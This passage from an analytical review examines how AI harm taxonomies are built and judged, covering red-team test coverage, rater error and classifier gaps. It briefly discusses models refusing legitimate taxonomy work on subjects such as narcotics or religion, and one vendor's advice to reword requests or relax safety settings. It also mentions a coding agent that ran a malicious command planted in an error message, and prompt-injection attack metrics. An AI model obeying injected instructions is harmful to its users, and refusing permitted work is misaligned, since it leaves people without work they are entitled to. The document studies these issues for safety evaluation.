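The 97% recall is probably too high because it comes from a balanced sample of 50 posts that the model had accepted and 50 that it had rejected. In the full collection, the model rejected about nine posts for every one it accepted. The scores imply that one of the 50 rejected posts was really about an AI harm. If the model wrongly rejected 2% of all the posts it rejected, it missed about 100,000 relevant posts, and its recall was closer to 80%, though one missed post is too few for a firm estimate.

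The merging steps had no such check. Rowe and colleagues tested the resulting taxonomy only by comparing it with an expert one, and they acknowledge that human researchers might have divided the same posts differently. The third step also discarded 23,000 of the 43,000 merged concepts because they appeared in the fewest posts. Some were surely trivial, but this step would also have removed any serious harm that was rarely mentioned.

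The researchers selected forums using posts from May and June 2026, the last two months of the period, and left out those with fewer than 60 eligible posts in that time. They could easily have missed a community that complained about some harm in early 2025 and then went quiet. Reddit's users are also more likely than the public to be young, male, American and highly educated.

### What the Reddit and MIT taxonomies each lack

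The expert taxonomy in the comparison came from the MIT AI Risk Repository and has 24 categories below its top level. Two researchers compared names and descriptions by hand and judged that the Reddit taxonomy fully covered 13 of the 24, partly covered eight and did not cover three. Its completeness is 54% counting only full matches, or 88% counting partial matches as well.

The three categories missing from the Reddit taxonomy are the concentration of power and unfair distribution of benefits, environmental harm, and the welfare and rights of AI systems. One partial match is the category for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, where the Reddit taxonomy covers cyberattacks but not weapons development. Another is transparency, where it covers unexplained bans and bills but not the difficulty of understanding how a model reaches its answers. The other six partial matches are loss of human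 agency, competitive dynamics, governance failure, AI pursuing its own goals, dangerous capabilities, and risks from several AI systems interacting.

Rowe and colleagues found posts on the missing subjects, but too few to justify a category. More than 70% of the posts in the collection describe harm to the writer. When an automated system closes someone's account, that person knows what went wrong, but someone living near a polluting power station can't easily connect the smoke to a particular chatbot.

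The researchers list four harms that they say the MIT taxonomy lacks: unfair treatment of gig workers by algorithms, use of people's data for training without consent, the burden of premature AI adoption at work, and grief when a companion chatbot changes or disappears. In their own mapping, however, only the last is a wholly new category. They match gig work to MIT's category for inequality and declining job quality, and training without consent to its category for the devaluation of human effort. Premature adoption has no subcategory of its own in the researchers' taxonomy. Posts about it fall mostly under misleading claims by AI vendors, which they map as a partial match for MIT's category for competitive dynamics.

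The mapping links 40 of the 47 Reddit subnodes to an MIT category, either directly or through their parent. The other seven are grief over companions, anxiety about AI, predatory lending and four kinds of user frustration. The researchers started from the MIT list and matched it to their own, so MIT's definitions may still cover a subnode that has no link. Most of what the Reddit taxonomy added was detail within known categories.

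That detail can be useful. The MIT taxonomy has one main category for breaches of privacy, while the Reddit one has four: exposure of personal information, leaks of company data, training without consent, and surveillance. These call for different remedies, such as reliable deletion of chats for exposed personal information and an opt-out that survives software updates for training without consent. Each category also has enough posts to justify separating it, from about 6,900 for company data to 36,000 for personal information.

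### Harms newer than the training data

Grief over companion chatbots also shows what a model's training can miss. Rowe and colleagues assigned about 8,500 posts to this subnode. The number of posts jumped in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and at first withdrew GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o for good. Smaller rises came after the companion service Character.AI restricted users under 18 and after it later phased out older models. Some users wrote as if bereaved, while others said they only wanted the old model's tone back.

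The number of posts about AI agents rose steeply in early 2026, as software that acts on a user's computer became common. In one case, a coding agent encountered an installation error containing a malicious command and ran the command to fix the error, which gave a hacker access to the machine.

A model trained before these events has no record of them. It might still predict that people will mourn a lost companion, because earlier text describes attachment to chatbots. But a harm that the model can only infer is likely to appear in few of its lists, so it may be missed even if the model proposes categories many times. Expert taxonomies can also be late, since revising them may take months or years. As a partial remedy, a team using Simula could supply last month's complaints as sample data and have the model draw categories from them.

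User reports of new harms are also hard to interpret because they mix what people fear with what they have experienced. The largest subnode under psychological harm, with about 41,000 posts, is anxiety about AI and its effects on work and society. The anxiety is real, but the posts do not establish that the feared events have happened.

### Harms specific to a language or country

Most of the taxonomies discussed so far come from English-speaking institutions. *AfriGuard* (2026) describes a ten-category taxonomy for safety work in African languages. Its developers began with JailbreakBench, an existing set of harmful requests, and the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic. They then consulted two experts on AI ethics and governance in Africa and drew on an African AI policy framework. The taxonomy suits African settings better than a translated list would, but it still starts from American company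 policies, as the 2020 typology did, and much of its local knowledge comes from a few people.

The benchmark in *Pluralis v0.1* (2026) uses two taxonomies. One adapts the first MLCommons list of safety hazards, and the other covers breaches of local custom, such as giving a taboo gift or using the wrong honorific. The evaluator applies both in the context of a particular country. For example, its safety judgements account for Singapore's limits on importing e-cigarettes and India's restrictions on imaging for sex selection.

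Some local harms can go under an existing category. Advice on importing e-cigarettes, for example, could go under crime, provided that the category's rules vary by country. A taboo gift needs a new category because it has no obvious place in a list of crimes and hazards. A completeness score based on category names would detect a missing category but not a missing country-specific rule.

Translation can hide harms even when the category exists. The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites research in which harmful content changed meaning in translation, so multilingual safety systems missed it. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) examined 20 datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French and found no native-language material on self-harm or sexual content in Hausa or Swahili. Both are standard categories in English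 taxonomies, so the datasets lack knowledge of how speakers talk about these subjects, not the categories themselves. More data in general may not fill this gap, because Swahili has more safety datasets than Hausa but lacks material on the same two subjects.

User reports could help here, but only if someone collects them in the right languages. The Reddit researchers tested their method only on English posts.

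### Harms that victims seldom post about

Some victims never write a public complaint. Children who suffer abuse often reveal it indirectly, in pieces, or in the middle of a conversation about something else, and may later take it back. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) gives the example of a girl who asks a chatbot for help with volcano homework and mentions that her arm hurts because her mother's boyfriend gets angry when she makes mistakes. The Reddit method would be very unlikely to find such a case because it required a public post of at least 50 words about a harm connected with AI.

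Experts have also overlooked users who reveal that another person is harming them. Egal and Taskin examined 174 categories from 17 safety taxonomies and child-safety benchmarks, including AILuminate. Of the 144 with definitions clear enough to classify, 104 describe what a model writes, 25 describe what the user intends, and 15 describe the user's own situation or the effect on the user. None covers such disclosures. KORA, a benchmark that more than 30 child-safety experts helped develop, has a category for domestic harm and neglect, but its definition concerns what the chatbot must not say.

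The two researchers also sent five invented messages to six consumer chatbots. None of the 30 responses contained the kind of open, non-leading question that specialists recommend when a child hints at abuse. All six chatbots recognised the danger when a child explicitly described the abuse of a friend and asked how to keep it secret, but they did much worse when the child mentioned their own situation in passing. Five messages are too few to measure how often chatbots fail.

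This gap comes partly from the purpose of the lists. A taxonomy of harmful content has no obvious category for a harmless message from someone in danger. A model trained on plenty of child-protection research may still omit this case because it was asked for types of harmful content. Asking for "situations in which a user may need protection" would probably produce a different taxonomy.

Adding the category would leave open what a chatbot should do. Children often complain about their parents, so a sensitive detector would raise many false alarms. Most safety classifiers respond to a match by blocking or refusing, which would silence the child. Alerting a parent could be dangerous if that parent is the abuser. Egal and Taskin therefore propose the category as something to test for, not a detector.

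The number of posts is also a poor guide to how serious a harm is. In the Reddit collection, about 99,500 posts describe minor annoyances and about 5,400 describe severe mental health crises. People in the worst situations may be unable to post.

### Harms a model declines to describe

Models can also refuse to write parts of a harm taxonomy. Graphwise's *LLM Content Safety and Filtering Issues* (2026), a help page for a commercial taxonomy-building tool, warns customers that the underlying model sometimes will not generate concepts on legitimate subjects, such as narcotics, money laundering, religion and political movements. The page shows that these refusals occur in ordinary use but does not report how often.

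It suggests three remedies, including trying again and having an administrator relax the safety settings. Trying again can work because a model may refuse once and comply the next time. If a model refused half of its calls at random, the chance of seven refusals in a row would be below 1%, so Simula's repeated proposals would solve the problem, but they wouldn't help if the model refused every time.

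The third is to reword the request. Graphwise suggests asking for a scientific taxonomy of controlled substances for pharmaceutical compliance instead of a list of illegal drugs. The model may then answer, but its categories may suit a compliance officer, who needs drugs sorted by legal status, better than a moderator, who needs to know how people advertise and sell them.

When a model refuses outright, the user knows that something is missing. But a model could also answer and leave out the most disturbing categories, and the taxonomy would still look complete. Comparing it with an expert list is a sensible precaution for subjects such as child sexual abuse, where experts have already written down the categories that a cautious model might omit.

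### Pooling and voting across models

Different models have different gaps, so a team might ask several for a taxonomy and combine the answers. The rule for combining them affects which categories survive. Simula pools all the answers and keeps whatever the critic accepts. This rule would also work with several models, and it could keep a category that only one of them proposed.

Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *HalluPeer*, used a vote between models instead. Their taxonomy covers false claims in peer reviews of scientific papers, such as a wrong number or an invented comparison. Three models each expanded the same nine starting categories into a tree, and the researchers used Qwen3-32B's tree as the main one. They converted each node's name and description into an embedding and kept the node only if its similarity to a node in another model's tree was above 0.8. Several models then compared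 some 86,800 pairs of the remaining nodes for overlap, which implies that about 420 nodes were left. The models flagged 434 pairs, which human experts reviewed. The final taxonomy has 265 nodes.

A small invented example shows the difference. Three models list the harms of a companion chatbot, and model A's list is the main one:

| Category | Proposed by | Pooling, before the critic | HalluPeer's vote |
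|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging self-harm | A, B, C | Keeps | Keeps |
| Emotional dependence | A, B | Keeps | Keeps |
| Boring conversations | A | Keeps | Removes |
| Grief when the companion changes | A | Keeps | Removes |
| Leaked conversations | B, C | Keeps | Never considers |

The vote rightly removes boring conversations, which model A included by mistake, since they are a disappointment rather than a harm. It also removes grief, a correct category that only one model found. Two models list leaked conversations, but the vote leaves them out because they are not in the main tree and it can only remove nodes from that tree. Pooling gives five categories, four of them sound, while voting gives only two of those four.

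The effect is easy to calculate if the models are independent. Suppose that each proposes a given category with probability p. Then:

Chance that pooling includes it = 1 − (1 − p)³

Chance that HalluPeer's vote keeps it = p × [1 − (1 − p)²]

| Chance per model (p) | One model alone | Pooling three | HalluPeer's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 99.9% | 89.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 87.5% | 37.5% |
| 10% | 10% | 27.1% | 1.9% |

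Neither formula depends on whether the category is correct. A vote measures how common an idea is among models, so it tests quality only if errors are rarer than good categories. A vote on harms can reject the most valuable additions, because often few models think of them, and it can accept a mistake shared by models that learned from similar text.

The similarity threshold adds some noise because answers with different ideas can still score above 0.8, as Schaeffer and colleagues found. Some nodes could therefore have survived because another tree contained a related idea rather than the same one. Refusals would also distort the vote, since a type of abuse can't get a second vote if all but one of the models refuse to describe it.

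Voting suits HalluPeer better than it would suit a harm taxonomy. Lin and colleagues use each leaf as an instruction for planting a particular error in a review, so an unclear category would produce flawed test data. In a harm taxonomy, a missing category can leave a danger untested, which is worse than the effort wasted on an unnecessary one. The Reddit pipeline also has a vote, with posts in place of models. This vote favors common concepts, which helps explain why weapons development did not get a category.

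A team could pool the trees and use the vote only to decide which categories a person should check. Categories with several votes would go straight to the usual review for duplicates, and a person would look at each of the rest. In the companion example, those are boring conversations and grief, and a reviewer could decide on both in a minute.

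## Test coverage in red-teaming

Once a team has settled on a taxonomy, its red-teamers need prompts for the nodes. Test coverage is the share of a taxonomy's nodes that have at least one item in a test set. It differs from total coverage, which compares two taxonomies and involves no prompts.

### Coverage level by level

Davidson and colleagues calculate test coverage separately for each level of a taxonomy. They show a model the whole taxonomy and have it link each item in a dataset to the most relevant node. The score for a level is the share of its nodes that have at least one item linked to them.

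Take a small invented taxonomy for a companion chatbot, with three groups, six types and 12 leaves:

| Group | Type | Leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Emotional dependence | Discouraging friendships; guilt about leaving |
| | Spending pressure | Pushing upgrades; asking for gifts |
| Privacy | Intrusive questions | Asking for an address; asking for photos |
| | Leaks | Repeating other users' secrets; sharing chats |
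| Bad advice | Health | Stopping medication; extreme dieting |
| | Money | Risky investments; payday loans |

Two red teams write 12 prompts each. Team A writes one for every leaf. Team B writes five on extreme dieting, three on stopping medication, two on risky investments and two on asking for an address. A prompt for a leaf also counts towards the type and group above it. Suppose the chatbot handles all of team A's prompts well but gives a harmful response to all five of team B's prompts on dieting:

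| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Groups covered | 3/3 = 100% | 2/3 = 67% |
| Types covered | 6/6 = 100% | 3/6 = 50% |
| Leaves covered | 12/12 = 100% | 4/12 = 33% |
| Failure rate | 0/12 = 0% | 5/12 = 42% |
| Leaves with a failure | 0/12 = 0% | 1/12 = 8% |

The failure rate, which researchers often call the attack success rate, is the share of prompts that draw a harmful response. Team A tested every harm category and found no weaknesses, while Team B found a serious weakness but did not test for manipulation.

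One prompt per leaf is also a very light test. If the chatbot fails on 10% of the possible prompts for a leaf, a single prompt will miss the problem nine times out of ten. The team would need 22 prompts on that leaf for a 90% chance of seeing at least one failure.

The last row of the table shows a stricter kind of coverage, which *AutoPI* (2026) uses for prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Its taxonomy sorts attack techniques, and a technique counts as covered only if it has succeeded at least once. An attacker who breaks many scenarios with one technique therefore gets a high success rate but low coverage. Coverage also grows with the number of successes, so the study compares attackers at an equal sample size.

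Any coverage figure depends on how the taxonomy is divided into categories. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) audited research papers on attacks against language models and found at least one paper for 401 of the 507 lowest-level categories in its taxonomy, or 79%. It warns that merging or splitting categories would change its coverage statistics. In a manual check of 76 attacks that its software had extracted from papers, five were in the wrong category. In a large test set, such mistakes tend to inflate coverage. If a model misplaces 5% of 1,000 prompts, those 50 prompts could land in empty categories and make them look covered.

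### Turning nodes into prompts

A node such as "risky investments" is only a topic. To turn it into a test, someone has to decide who is asking, in what form, and for what purpose. Those choices can come from other lists or trees.

*AART* (Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues, 2023) describes an early method for generating red-teaming prompts from lists written by a language model. The model wrote three lists: harmful concepts, text formats such as letters or social media posts, and regions of the world. Developers could edit the lists and choose how many prompts they wanted for each entry. The model then wrote prompts that combined a concept with a format and a region. For a demonstration, the researchers left the lists unedited and produced 3,269 prompts.

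AART measured coverage by searching its prompts for keywords. The prompts averaged 0.38 matches for concepts, 0.15 for formats and 0.41 for regions, while none of four existing datasets scored above 0.11 on any of the three. The comparison favors AART, because the other datasets were for different applications and didn't need to mention formats or regions. But keyword searches also miss a lot, since a prompt about a famous statue can cover Italy without naming it. When the researchers read 120 of their prompts, they found the intended concept in 99% and the intended region in 97%. Coverage was still uneven. Five regions accounted for 53% of all regional keywords, and 13 formats appeared in only one prompt each.

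Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *SAGE-RT*, criticized AART's prompts for being repetitive and often beginning the same way. They started from ALERT, an existing taxonomy with six groups and 32 types, and had a model add about ten narrower topics to each type. An uncensored model then wrote articles, blog posts and other texts about each topic, and another model extracted prompts from them in nine styles, such as role-play and coding tasks. The texts were meant to bring up subtopics missing from the expanded taxonomy. This process produced about 51,000 prompts.

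Their "attack success rate" is the share of harm types in which a model failed on at least one prompt. GPT-4o scored 100% on the 32 types. The 51,000 prompts come to about 1,600 per type. If the researchers used them all, a model that failed on only one prompt in 300 would have a 99.5% chance of failing at least once in any given type. The score is therefore a kind of coverage, like the last row of the companion-chatbot table, and is compatible with a model that handles more than 99% of prompts safely.

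Repeated attempts at one prompt also raise the measured success rate. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sent 160 requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a high temperature and with no attack technique. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success for the attacker. An earlier study had reported 88% for its best attack on the same model, also after about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but much of that attack's apparent strength may have come from the number of attempts.

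Simula combines whole trees instead of lists. A model first decides which trees to combine and how much weight to give each combination, to keep a horror theme out of a story for toddlers, for example. The system then draws a node from each tree. In one of Davidson and colleagues' examples, "house cat", "poem" and "travel enthusiast" become a request for a haiku about a cat that goes on an adventure. For a safety test, the nodes could be a kind of harm, a target and a medium. The model writes several scenarios for each set of nodes and picks one at random. It makes some of the scenarios more complex, then writes the final item. A critic checks that the item still matches the scenario.

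Covering every node is much easier than covering every combination. The earlier example of 20 kinds of harm, 10 targets and 5 media gives 1,000 combinations. If the system draws 1,000 times at random, each kind of harm gets about 50 prompts, but the expected share of combinations covered is only

1 − (1 − 1/1000)^1000 = 63%.

*CART* (2026) tracks combinations of risk and capability in a matrix, with a row for each risk and a column for each of nine capabilities that a prompt can exercise. If there were ten risks, ten well-chosen prompts could cover every row and column but leave 80 of the 90 cells empty. Some empty cells make no sense as tests, so 100% coverage is not always a sensible target.

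Simula's procedure can also hide gaps. It discards items that the critic rejects and keeps drawing nodes until the dataset reaches its planned size. If the model refuses to write about one kind of abuse, prompts on other subjects will replace the missing ones. The dataset will have the planned number of items, and only a coverage check will reveal the empty node.

### Testing a dataset on its own tree

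Davidson and colleagues used test coverage to compare real datasets with Simula's synthetic versions. The datasets dealt with cybersecurity, law, mathematics and general exam questions, but none dealt with harmful content. In samples of 1,000 items, the real data almost always covered less of the taxonomy than the synthetic data. The real data was sometimes more diverse than the synthetic data and sometimes less when measured by embeddings, which don't depend on a taxonomy.

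The coverage result is partly circular because Simula generated the synthetic items from nodes in its own taxonomies, then used the same taxonomies to score both the synthetic and the real data. The people who wrote the real questions had never seen these taxonomies. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion that the real data misses large parts of a subject depends on their taxonomies covering that subject comprehensively.

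The choice of tree can greatly affect coverage scores. Suppose experts and a model each write a tree with 20 leaves, 12 of which appear in both trees, and each side then writes one prompt per leaf of its own tree. On the model's tree, the model's prompts cover 100% of the leaves and the experts' prompts cover 60%. On the experts' tree, the scores are reversed. A fairer comparison would use a third tree, or the 28 distinct leaves of the two trees combined, of which each set of prompts would cover 71%.

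Red-teamers run into a similar problem when they borrow categories. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 53 reused an existing taxonomy, while only four proposed one. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), based on interviews with red-teamers, reports that those who reused datasets often took their idea of diversity from the datasets' categories. A team that takes both its prompts and its checklist from the same source should expect high coverage, even if that source omits some harms.

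A third taxonomy does not help if it has the same gap as the others. A test set could cover every category in the 17 taxonomies and benchmarks that Egal and Taskin audited and still include no message from a child being hurt by someone at home.

Test sets that share a category name may not test the same thing, and they can rank models differently. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) ran 13 models on five safety benchmarks that take their categories from AI companies' usage policies, then compared how the benchmarks ranked the models within each category. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.84 for fraud and deception, 0.39 for hate, harassment and violence, and 0.29 for privacy.

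Coverage on a synthetic tree is still useful for finding possible gaps in a real test set. If the set has no prompts for 30 nodes, a person can go through those nodes and decide which are real gaps. Coverage is better used this way than as evidence that synthetic data covers a subject more fully.

### The NodeSyn study

Test coverage is useful if it helps red-teamers find failures. In *NodeSyn*, Rashid, Yang and colleagues (2026) at Google tested whether a more detailed taxonomy does this. Their method, originally called NodeSynth, builds a three-level tree and turns its branches into prompts.

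A language model wrote the first two levels of the taxonomy, and experts revised them. Eleven researchers with backgrounds in linguistics and the social effects of technology then reviewed the result for accuracy, completeness, specificity and relevance. Three reviewers judged each sample by majority vote, and agreement was at least 90%.

The experts disagreed much more at the third level, and reviewing every new tree by hand would have taken too long. The team therefore fine-tuned a model to write this level, using 2,576 examples from experts. The examples covered safety policies and sensitive subjects such as education and religion, in English, Indonesian, Brazilian Portuguese, Hindi and Mexican Spanish.

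The researchers tested the fine-tuned model in two ways. The first compared its lists of terms with the experts' using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of terms two lists share divided by the number of distinct terms across both. If each list has three terms and two are shared, the score is 2/4, or 0.5. Fine-tuning raised the average from 0.54 to 0.70. In the second, four experts rated branches on education and culture without knowing which model had written them. They gave the fine-tuned model an average accuracy of 88% and the original 60%. Both subjects were in the training data, so the results may not carry over to new ones.

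The fine-tuned model's instructions still require exactly three terms under each second-level topic, regardless of how many natural subdivisions the topic has.

To write prompts, NodeSyn searches the web for published work on each branch and extracts the countries, occupations and social groups involved. A template combines these details with the branch and the intended use. In a harmless example, the branch "Heritage, Culinary, Recipes" and the country Poland lead to a video prompt about a family baking a poppy seed roll for Christmas.

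The main experiment covered medical advice and self-harm. Four unnamed language models answered four sets of prompts: NodeSyn prompts from two levels of the tree, NodeSyn prompts from all three, prompts that a model wrote without a taxonomy, and texts by people. Another model rated the responses. On medical advice, a response failed if it tried to answer without disclosing that it came from an AI or that it was no substitute for a professional. On self-harm, a response failed if the rater considered it harmful or risky. The average failure rates over the four models were:

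| Prompts | Medical advice | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written, no taxonomy | 6.53% | 5.06% |
| Human-written | 23.62% | 7.89% |
| NodeSyn, two levels | 24.86% | 13.76% |
| NodeSyn, three levels | 29.78% | 16.47% |

The paper's headline figure, a failure rate five times that of human-written prompts, comes from one model on self-harm (9.89% versus 1.93%). On average, the failure rate for the three-level prompts was roughly twice that of human-written prompts for self-harm and about a quarter higher for medical advice. For one model on medical advice, the two rates were almost equal, at 32.29% and 31.80%.

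### What the third level added

The study's cleanest comparison is between two and three levels, because both sets came from the same pipeline. Failure rates rose for all four models in both subjects, by 0.5 to 6.1 percentage points.

Rashid and colleagues report one-tailed p-values of 0.0027 for medical advice and 0.0076 for self-harm, which are probably too small. The medical failure rates fit 348 two-level prompts and 288 three-level prompts, each answered by four models. These counts reproduce the published medical p-value only if all 2,544 responses are treated as independent. They aren't independent, because a prompt that one model fails on is likely to make another fail too. If all four models always failed on the same prompts, the p-values would be about 0.08 and 0.11. The correct values lie somewhere between these and the published ones, so the effect is likely but less certain than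 the paper suggests.

Two levels of the taxonomy were enough to produce most of NodeSyn's advantage over the prompts without a taxonomy (79% of it for medical advice and 76% for self-harm). The fine-tuned model wrote the third level. No set used third-level terms from the original model, so the experiment can't show how much the fine-tuning contributed.

Comparing two-level with three-level prompts can't separate the effect of coverage from that of specificity. A third-level term makes a prompt more detailed, and a detailed question may get a direct answer with no disclaimer wherever it falls in the taxonomy. To test this, the researchers could add details of similar length to the two-level prompts without using the taxonomy. They could also report how many nodes had at least one failure. Two topics, malpractice liability and emergency medical protocols, accounted for most of the failures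 on medical advice, so a higher failure rate did not necessarily mean that more nodes had failures.

### Comparisons with human-written prompts

The human-written self-harm texts came from a 2021 study on detecting suicidal posts in online forums. People wrote such posts for other people, not to test a chatbot. Many probably express distress openly, and models have had a lot of training in responding to that. NodeSyn's prompts, by contrast, are often written from a professional's point of view. Every prompt in its category on previous self-harm episodes was linked to healthcare professionals, and researchers' questions about the severity of injuries were among the largest sources of failures for one of the four models.

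The definition of failure may favour such prompts. A response on self-harm had to include specific and immediate help resources to count as safe, so a factual answer to a researcher could count as risky if it omitted a helpline. On medical advice, an answer about malpractice law could fail for not saying that the model isn't a doctor, while a response that gave exact drug doses after a disclaimer would pass. The extra failures may therefore include ordinary answers to reasonable questions as well as real dangers.

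The researchers checked that the prompts were relevant to their subject, but relevant prompts are not always a fair test of safety. Chouldechova and colleagues compared ten prompts on political activities from a published test set with the OpenAI policy that the prompts were supposed to violate. Complying with one would clearly have violated the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly harmless. A high failure rate on such prompts is therefore weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

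The prompts without a taxonomy are a weak baseline for a different reason. For medical advice, the instructions called for prompts that explicitly request a diagnosis, a drug or a treatment, and requests of this kind lead models to add a disclaimer. A stronger baseline would have used the same professions, countries and template as NodeSyn, but without the tree.

### Guard models and the rater

Rashid and colleagues also ran the self-harm material through three guard models, which they did not name. The guards first labelled the prompts, then the responses:

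| | Human-written | No taxonomy | NodeSyn, three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts passed as safe: guard A | 29.61% | 35.63% | 72.95% |
| Prompts passed as safe: guard B | 13.69% | 11.25% | 56.35% |
| Prompts passed as safe: guard C | 40.33% | 2.00% | 47.13% |
| Responses flagged: guard A | 0.07% | 0.19% | 0.56% |
| Responses flagged: guard B | 2.08% | 4.16% | 4.21% |
| Responses flagged: guard C | 0.60% | 0.56% | 1.44% |

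The researchers see "critical deficiencies" in the guards, which passed many NodeSyn prompts and flagged few of the responses that the rater had failed. They suggest that guards recognise explicit material and miss subtler cases. That could well be true, but a guard is right to pass a nurse's question about a patient's history. The study has no human labels showing which NodeSyn prompts a guard should have blocked, so the 56.35% figure mixes errors with correct decisions.

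The gap on responses similarly arose because the rater and guard C applied different rules. Guard C's instructions covered content about harming oneself or others, such as instructions for suicide, but did not mention missing help resources. The paper also reports p-values below 0.0001 for all comparisons of flagged responses. If these include the comparison between guard B's 4.21% and 4.16%, that p-value must be wrong, because a difference that small would need millions of responses to reach that level of significance.

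The rater had problems of its own. In a sample of 700 sets of prompt, response and rating, reviewers found 60 errors, or 8.57%. This is larger than the gain from the third level, although random errors would affect both sets of prompts about equally. The danger is that the rater makes more mistakes on one set than on the other. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula:

Expected failure rate = share of failures caught × true failure rate + share of safe responses wrongly flagged × (1 − true failure rate)

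Suppose the true failure rate is 12% for both sets and the rater catches 90% of failures. If it wrongly flags 5% of safe responses to two-level prompts and 8% of those to three-level prompts, the measured rates will be:

Two levels: 0.9 × 0.12 + 0.05 × 0.88 = 15.2%

Three levels: 0.9 × 0.12 + 0.08 × 0.88 = 17.8%

That 2.6-point difference is nearly as large as the 2.7-point difference in the self-harm experiment, even though the models are equally safe on both sets. The study gives no indication that the errors were distributed like this, but it doesn't report them separately for each set.

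Other studies confirm that the choice of rater matters. Wan and colleagues applied eight common evaluators to the same 1,040 responses from two models, and the failure rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One evaluator rated Llama 3 significantly less safe than Llama 2 (7.7% against 3.5%), while the human labels showed little difference between them. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that swapping the scoring method changed failure rates more than swapping the prompts did for eight of the 13 models, though they call this comparison suggestive because their sample is small.

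Good test coverage can also fail to reveal a harm if the evaluator has no category for it. OpenAI's moderation tool, one of Wan and colleagues' eight evaluators, has no category for misinformation. Of the 35 harmful responses it missed, 23 were answers to requests for misinformation, so the results barely showed this harm even though the test set covered it. A node is properly tested only if the test set has prompts for it and the evaluator can recognise a failure.

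Rashid and colleagues acknowledge relying on a single rater and recommend adding a second from another model family. Two raters with the same rubric would still both rate an answer without a helpline as risky, so a panel of clinicians would be a more informative check.

### Model-written against expert-written trees

None of the prompt sets in the NodeSyn study came from a taxonomy built only by experts. The study's own taxonomy combined model and expert work, since experts revised the upper levels and wrote the examples used for the third. The results support using a detailed taxonomy of this kind over using none, but no study seems to have directly tested whether a model's taxonomy finds more failures than an expert's.

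*Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) also combines expert and model work. Its 989 prompts cover seven areas of financial risk. Financial experts wrote the first prompts, and a model expanded them with templates based on regulations and past misconduct. The study does not compare its taxonomy with another, but its scoring would suit such a comparison. Three judge models grade each harmful response as low, medium or high in severity, with weights of 1/3, 2/3 and 1. A taxonomy that leads testers to one high-severity failure would then get as much credit as one that leads them to three low-severity failures.

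A direct test would give the same model an expert tree and a synthetic tree, have it write the same number of prompts from each with the same template, and mix the responses so that raters don't know which tree each came from. Researchers would have to measure coverage on both trees combined, for the reason given above. They would also need about 2,700 independent responses per tree to detect a difference like the one between 13.76% and 16.47% with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level. A test with roughly 300 prompts per set, as NodeSyn used for medical advice, would probably miss a difference of that size.

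## Coverage in safety classifiers

Developers use a taxonomy to decide what a safety classifier should learn to catch, and later to check whether it does. Classifier coverage is the set of taxonomy nodes on which tests have shown that the classifier works. It is stricter than test coverage, which doesn't require the classifier to do well on a node.

Developers of safety classifiers use a harm taxonomy in two ways. Before training, they use it to spread the examples over different kinds of harm, so that the classifier doesn't learn from thousands of insults and only three cases of grooming. After training, they use it to report accuracy for each kind of harm.

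### How an average hides a weak node

Suppose a team tests a classifier on 1,000 harmful posts with the following invented results:

| Node | Posts | Caught | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 500 | 485 | 97% |
| Threats | 200 | 190 | 95% |
| Scams | 200 | 190 | 95% |
| Self-harm | 80 | 76 | 95% |
| Grooming | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| All | 1,000 | 943 | 94.3% |

The classifier catches 94.3% of the harmful posts but almost none of the grooming posts. If the team adds 9,000 harmless posts and the classifier wrongly flags 2% of them, its overall accuracy is 97.6%, even though it still misses almost all the grooming. If the team counts a node as covered only when the classifier catches at least 90% of its posts, the classifier covers 4/5 of the nodes.

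Rare nodes are also hard to test. If the classifier caught all 20 grooming posts, we could be 95% confident only that it catches at least 86% of such posts. To show with the same confidence that it catches at least 95%, it would have to catch all of 59 posts. Testing every leaf of a 52-leaf tree this way would take 3,068 posts, so a finer tree gives a better diagnosis only if the test set grows with it.

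Published results contain gaps like the one in the table. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten classifiers on a tree with 52 leaves. It reports F1, which combines recall (the share of target items a classifier flags) with precision (the share of its flags that are correct). Google's ShieldGemma scored 92.7% on pornography but 39.2% on erotic content. Meta's Llama Guard 4 scored 97.8% on the promotion of suicide and zero on health risks.

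Some of the low scores in this test are less alarming than they look. The items that a classifier should leave unflagged are also harmful, but belong to a neighbouring category, so a classifier that detects harm in general will flag both kinds and lose precision. With equal numbers of each, flagging everything gives an F1 of 66.7%. This doesn't fully explain ShieldGemma's 39.2%. It must have missed more than half of the erotic content, unless the test had more items from the neighbouring category than erotic ones.

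### What Google has published

Davidson and Harkous state that Simula has been a "key enabler" for Google's Gemma family of open models, including ShieldGemma. They also call it the primary source of synthetic data for the Gemini safety classifiers, on users' devices and on Google's servers. They list scam detection in Android calls and spam filtering in Google Messages as other uses.

These statements show that Google trusts the system enough to use it in products with a very large number of users, but not how much the taxonomies help. Davidson and Harkous give no accuracy figures for these classifiers and don't compare them with classifiers trained without a taxonomy or with an expert-written one. Simula also varies its prompts, makes some of them harder and filters the results, and any of these steps could matter more than the taxonomy.

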